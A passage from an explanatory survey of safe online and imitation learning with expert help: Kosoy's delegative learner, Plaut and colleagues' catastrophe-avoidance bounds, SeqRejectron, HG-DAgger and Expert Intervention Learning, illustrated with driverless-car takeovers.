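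Kosoy's learner can instead delegate a single action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the dynamics and the advisor's habits, and one of them must be correct. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must choose a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some ε. It can otherwise act badly, so it need not be an expert. Regret compares the learner with the best possible policy, not with the advisor.

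At regular intervals, the learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of choosing that action. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If even one hypothesis rules the action out, the learner delegates. This works much like a validator in SeqRejectron, where one policy that disagrees is enough to trigger the stop. But the learner also learns about the advisor and the dynamics from each delegation, and it discards hypotheses that have become too improbable.

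The bounds depend on the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), where γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Total regret grows at most as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of delegations grows at most as the 1/4 power. Making the horizon 10,000 times as long raises the bound on total regret 1,000-fold but the bound on delegations only tenfold.

With realistic numbers, the guarantee takes a very long time to become useful. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and three actions, the advisor is optimal one time in ten, and Kosoy's measure of how bad a non-fatal error can be equals 1. Even if the unstated constant in the bound is 1, the bound drops below the worst possible regret only when the horizon exceeds about 60 million steps. At ten decisions a second, that is about 70 days of nonstop driving. The main reason is that the required horizon grows with the sixth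 power of the number of hypotheses.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of survival, while asking a mentor a limited number of questions. A learner that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.99% in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. To bring the total risk below 1%, it must keep the average risk per round to about one in a million. The total regret over all rounds therefore has to approach zero, which a low average error rate does not guarantee.

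Plaut and colleagues first show that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could master in the standard online setting, where mistakes do no lasting harm. For this case they give an algorithm whose regret and the share of rounds in which it asks a question both go to zero as the number of rounds grows, though the total number of questions may still grow without limit.

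*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a later paper in the same line of work, describes the basic rule. The learner acts by itself if the current state is close to states in which it has already asked a relevant question, and otherwise it asks the mentor. It never sees a reward, only the mentor's answers. The rule therefore depends on how one measures closeness. If firm snow and snow over ice count as close, the learner will apply the answer for one to the other.

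### One handoff learned offline or many questions asked online

| Approach | What the expert does | Benchmark for regret | Costs or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRejectron | Finishes the drive after one handoff | The expert alone | Never observed |
| Rayan and Tewari | Finishes the sequence after one handoff | The best rejector | Observed in training |
| Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues | Drives whenever the upper layer picks it | The best switching policy | Known |
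| Kosoy | Takes single actions | The best policy | Known |
| Plaut and colleagues | Answers single questions | The mentor | Never observed |

A learner that can ask questions in N gets the expert's actions there, which SeqRejectron lacks. At the snowy bend, this learner asks, sees the expert brake, and may be able to brake by itself the next time, whereas SeqRejectron hands over at that bend on every drive.

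The online learner, however, needs an expert who can repeatedly respond within a single step. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds spans 27 steps. Asking the expert one question at a time suits slower tasks, such as choosing a dose every few hours or guiding a driverless taxi that can wait for an answer at a traffic light that is out. A slow expert also causes some loss in a single handoff, but only once per drive.

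The two approaches can be combined. If the car records what the expert does after each handoff in N, the engineer can add the recordings to the demonstrations and remove every policy that contradicts them. A recording of the expert braking at the bend eliminates the coasting policy, so no disagreement remains at the bend and the car keeps control there on later drives. Goel and colleagues do not study this extension, but their argument for deterministic policies seems to cover it. The argument requires only that the expert's policy remain among the candidates, and the expert's own actions can never rule that policy out.

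### Takeovers as training data

Robotics researchers had already turned takeovers into training data. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) addresses a problem with DAgger. When a person's corrections affect the car only some of the time, or not at all, the steering feels delayed and the person overcorrects. Those overcorrections then become training labels. In HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, the human watches the learner, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and keeps full control until the car is safe again. Only these stretches of human driving become new training data.

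The method also yields a handoff threshold. The learner is an ensemble of networks, and Kelly and colleagues call the spread of the networks' outputs "doubt". They record the doubt at each takeover and set the threshold to its average over the last quarter of takeovers, when the learner is closest to its final form.

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 human actions, and received 2,000 more over five rounds. In simulation, the trained learner had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from states with doubt below the threshold and 7.5 from states above it. It left the road 0.6 and 12.1 times per kilometre, respectively.

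Kelly and colleagues then tested the policies in a real car among simulated obstacles. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's policy did each once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The first two policies each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues warn that there was too little data for firm conclusions.

They proposed that a future system could use doubt to decide when to return control to a more cautious controller. The averaged threshold would often trigger this handoff late. It is an average of the doubt levels at the recorded takeovers, so in a good share of them the human had stepped in while doubt was still below it.

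HG-DAgger discards everything the learner did before a takeover. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, use that part as well, on the grounds that a supervisor who does nothing is also giving an opinion. They sort the recorded driving into three groups:

- what the learner did while the human saw no need to step in, which counts as good enough;
- the learner's last steps before a takeover, which count as bad;
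- the human's actions after the takeover, which the learner should imitate.

The algorithm fits a score to every combination of state and action. The score must be below a threshold for good driving and above it for bad driving, and in the third group the human's action must score lowest. The learner then drives by choosing the action with the lowest score. Spencer and colleagues show that a learner trained only on the human's recoveries may become perfect at recovering and still keep getting into trouble, because nothing in the data rewards it for avoiding trouble.

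In a test with a one-tenth-scale car and a human supervisor, the learners had to make a sharp right turn without hitting anything.

| Method | Human-controlled samples needed | Total samples needed | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | More than 1,680 (never succeeded) | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
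| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with less data, but it weaved because its training set was mostly abrupt recoveries. Expert Intervention Learning was almost as smooth as the human. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily the expert stepped in. Learning slowed when the expert intervened too early, because the learner didn't see its own mistakes, and also when the expert waited too long, because the learner then had almost nothing to learn from.

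Their label for bad driving is a rough guess at which actions made the takeover necessary. In the small-car experiments, it covered a window of the last 15 steps before the takeover, or about three metres. A window that is too long also includes harmless actions. For example, if the expert takes over at step 4 of the ten-step drive, a three-step window labels all the fast driving before the takeover as bad, although the dangerous action would have been the one at step 4, which the takeover prevented.

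In RoG-DAgger, a recent successor, an estimated point of no return replaces the supervisor's judgement of when to step in. A human supervisor who feels uneasy will usually act well before that point, which deprives the learner of some instructive near misses but leaves time to react. Kelly and colleagues rule out their own method for tasks in which a person cannot recognise danger and respond quickly.
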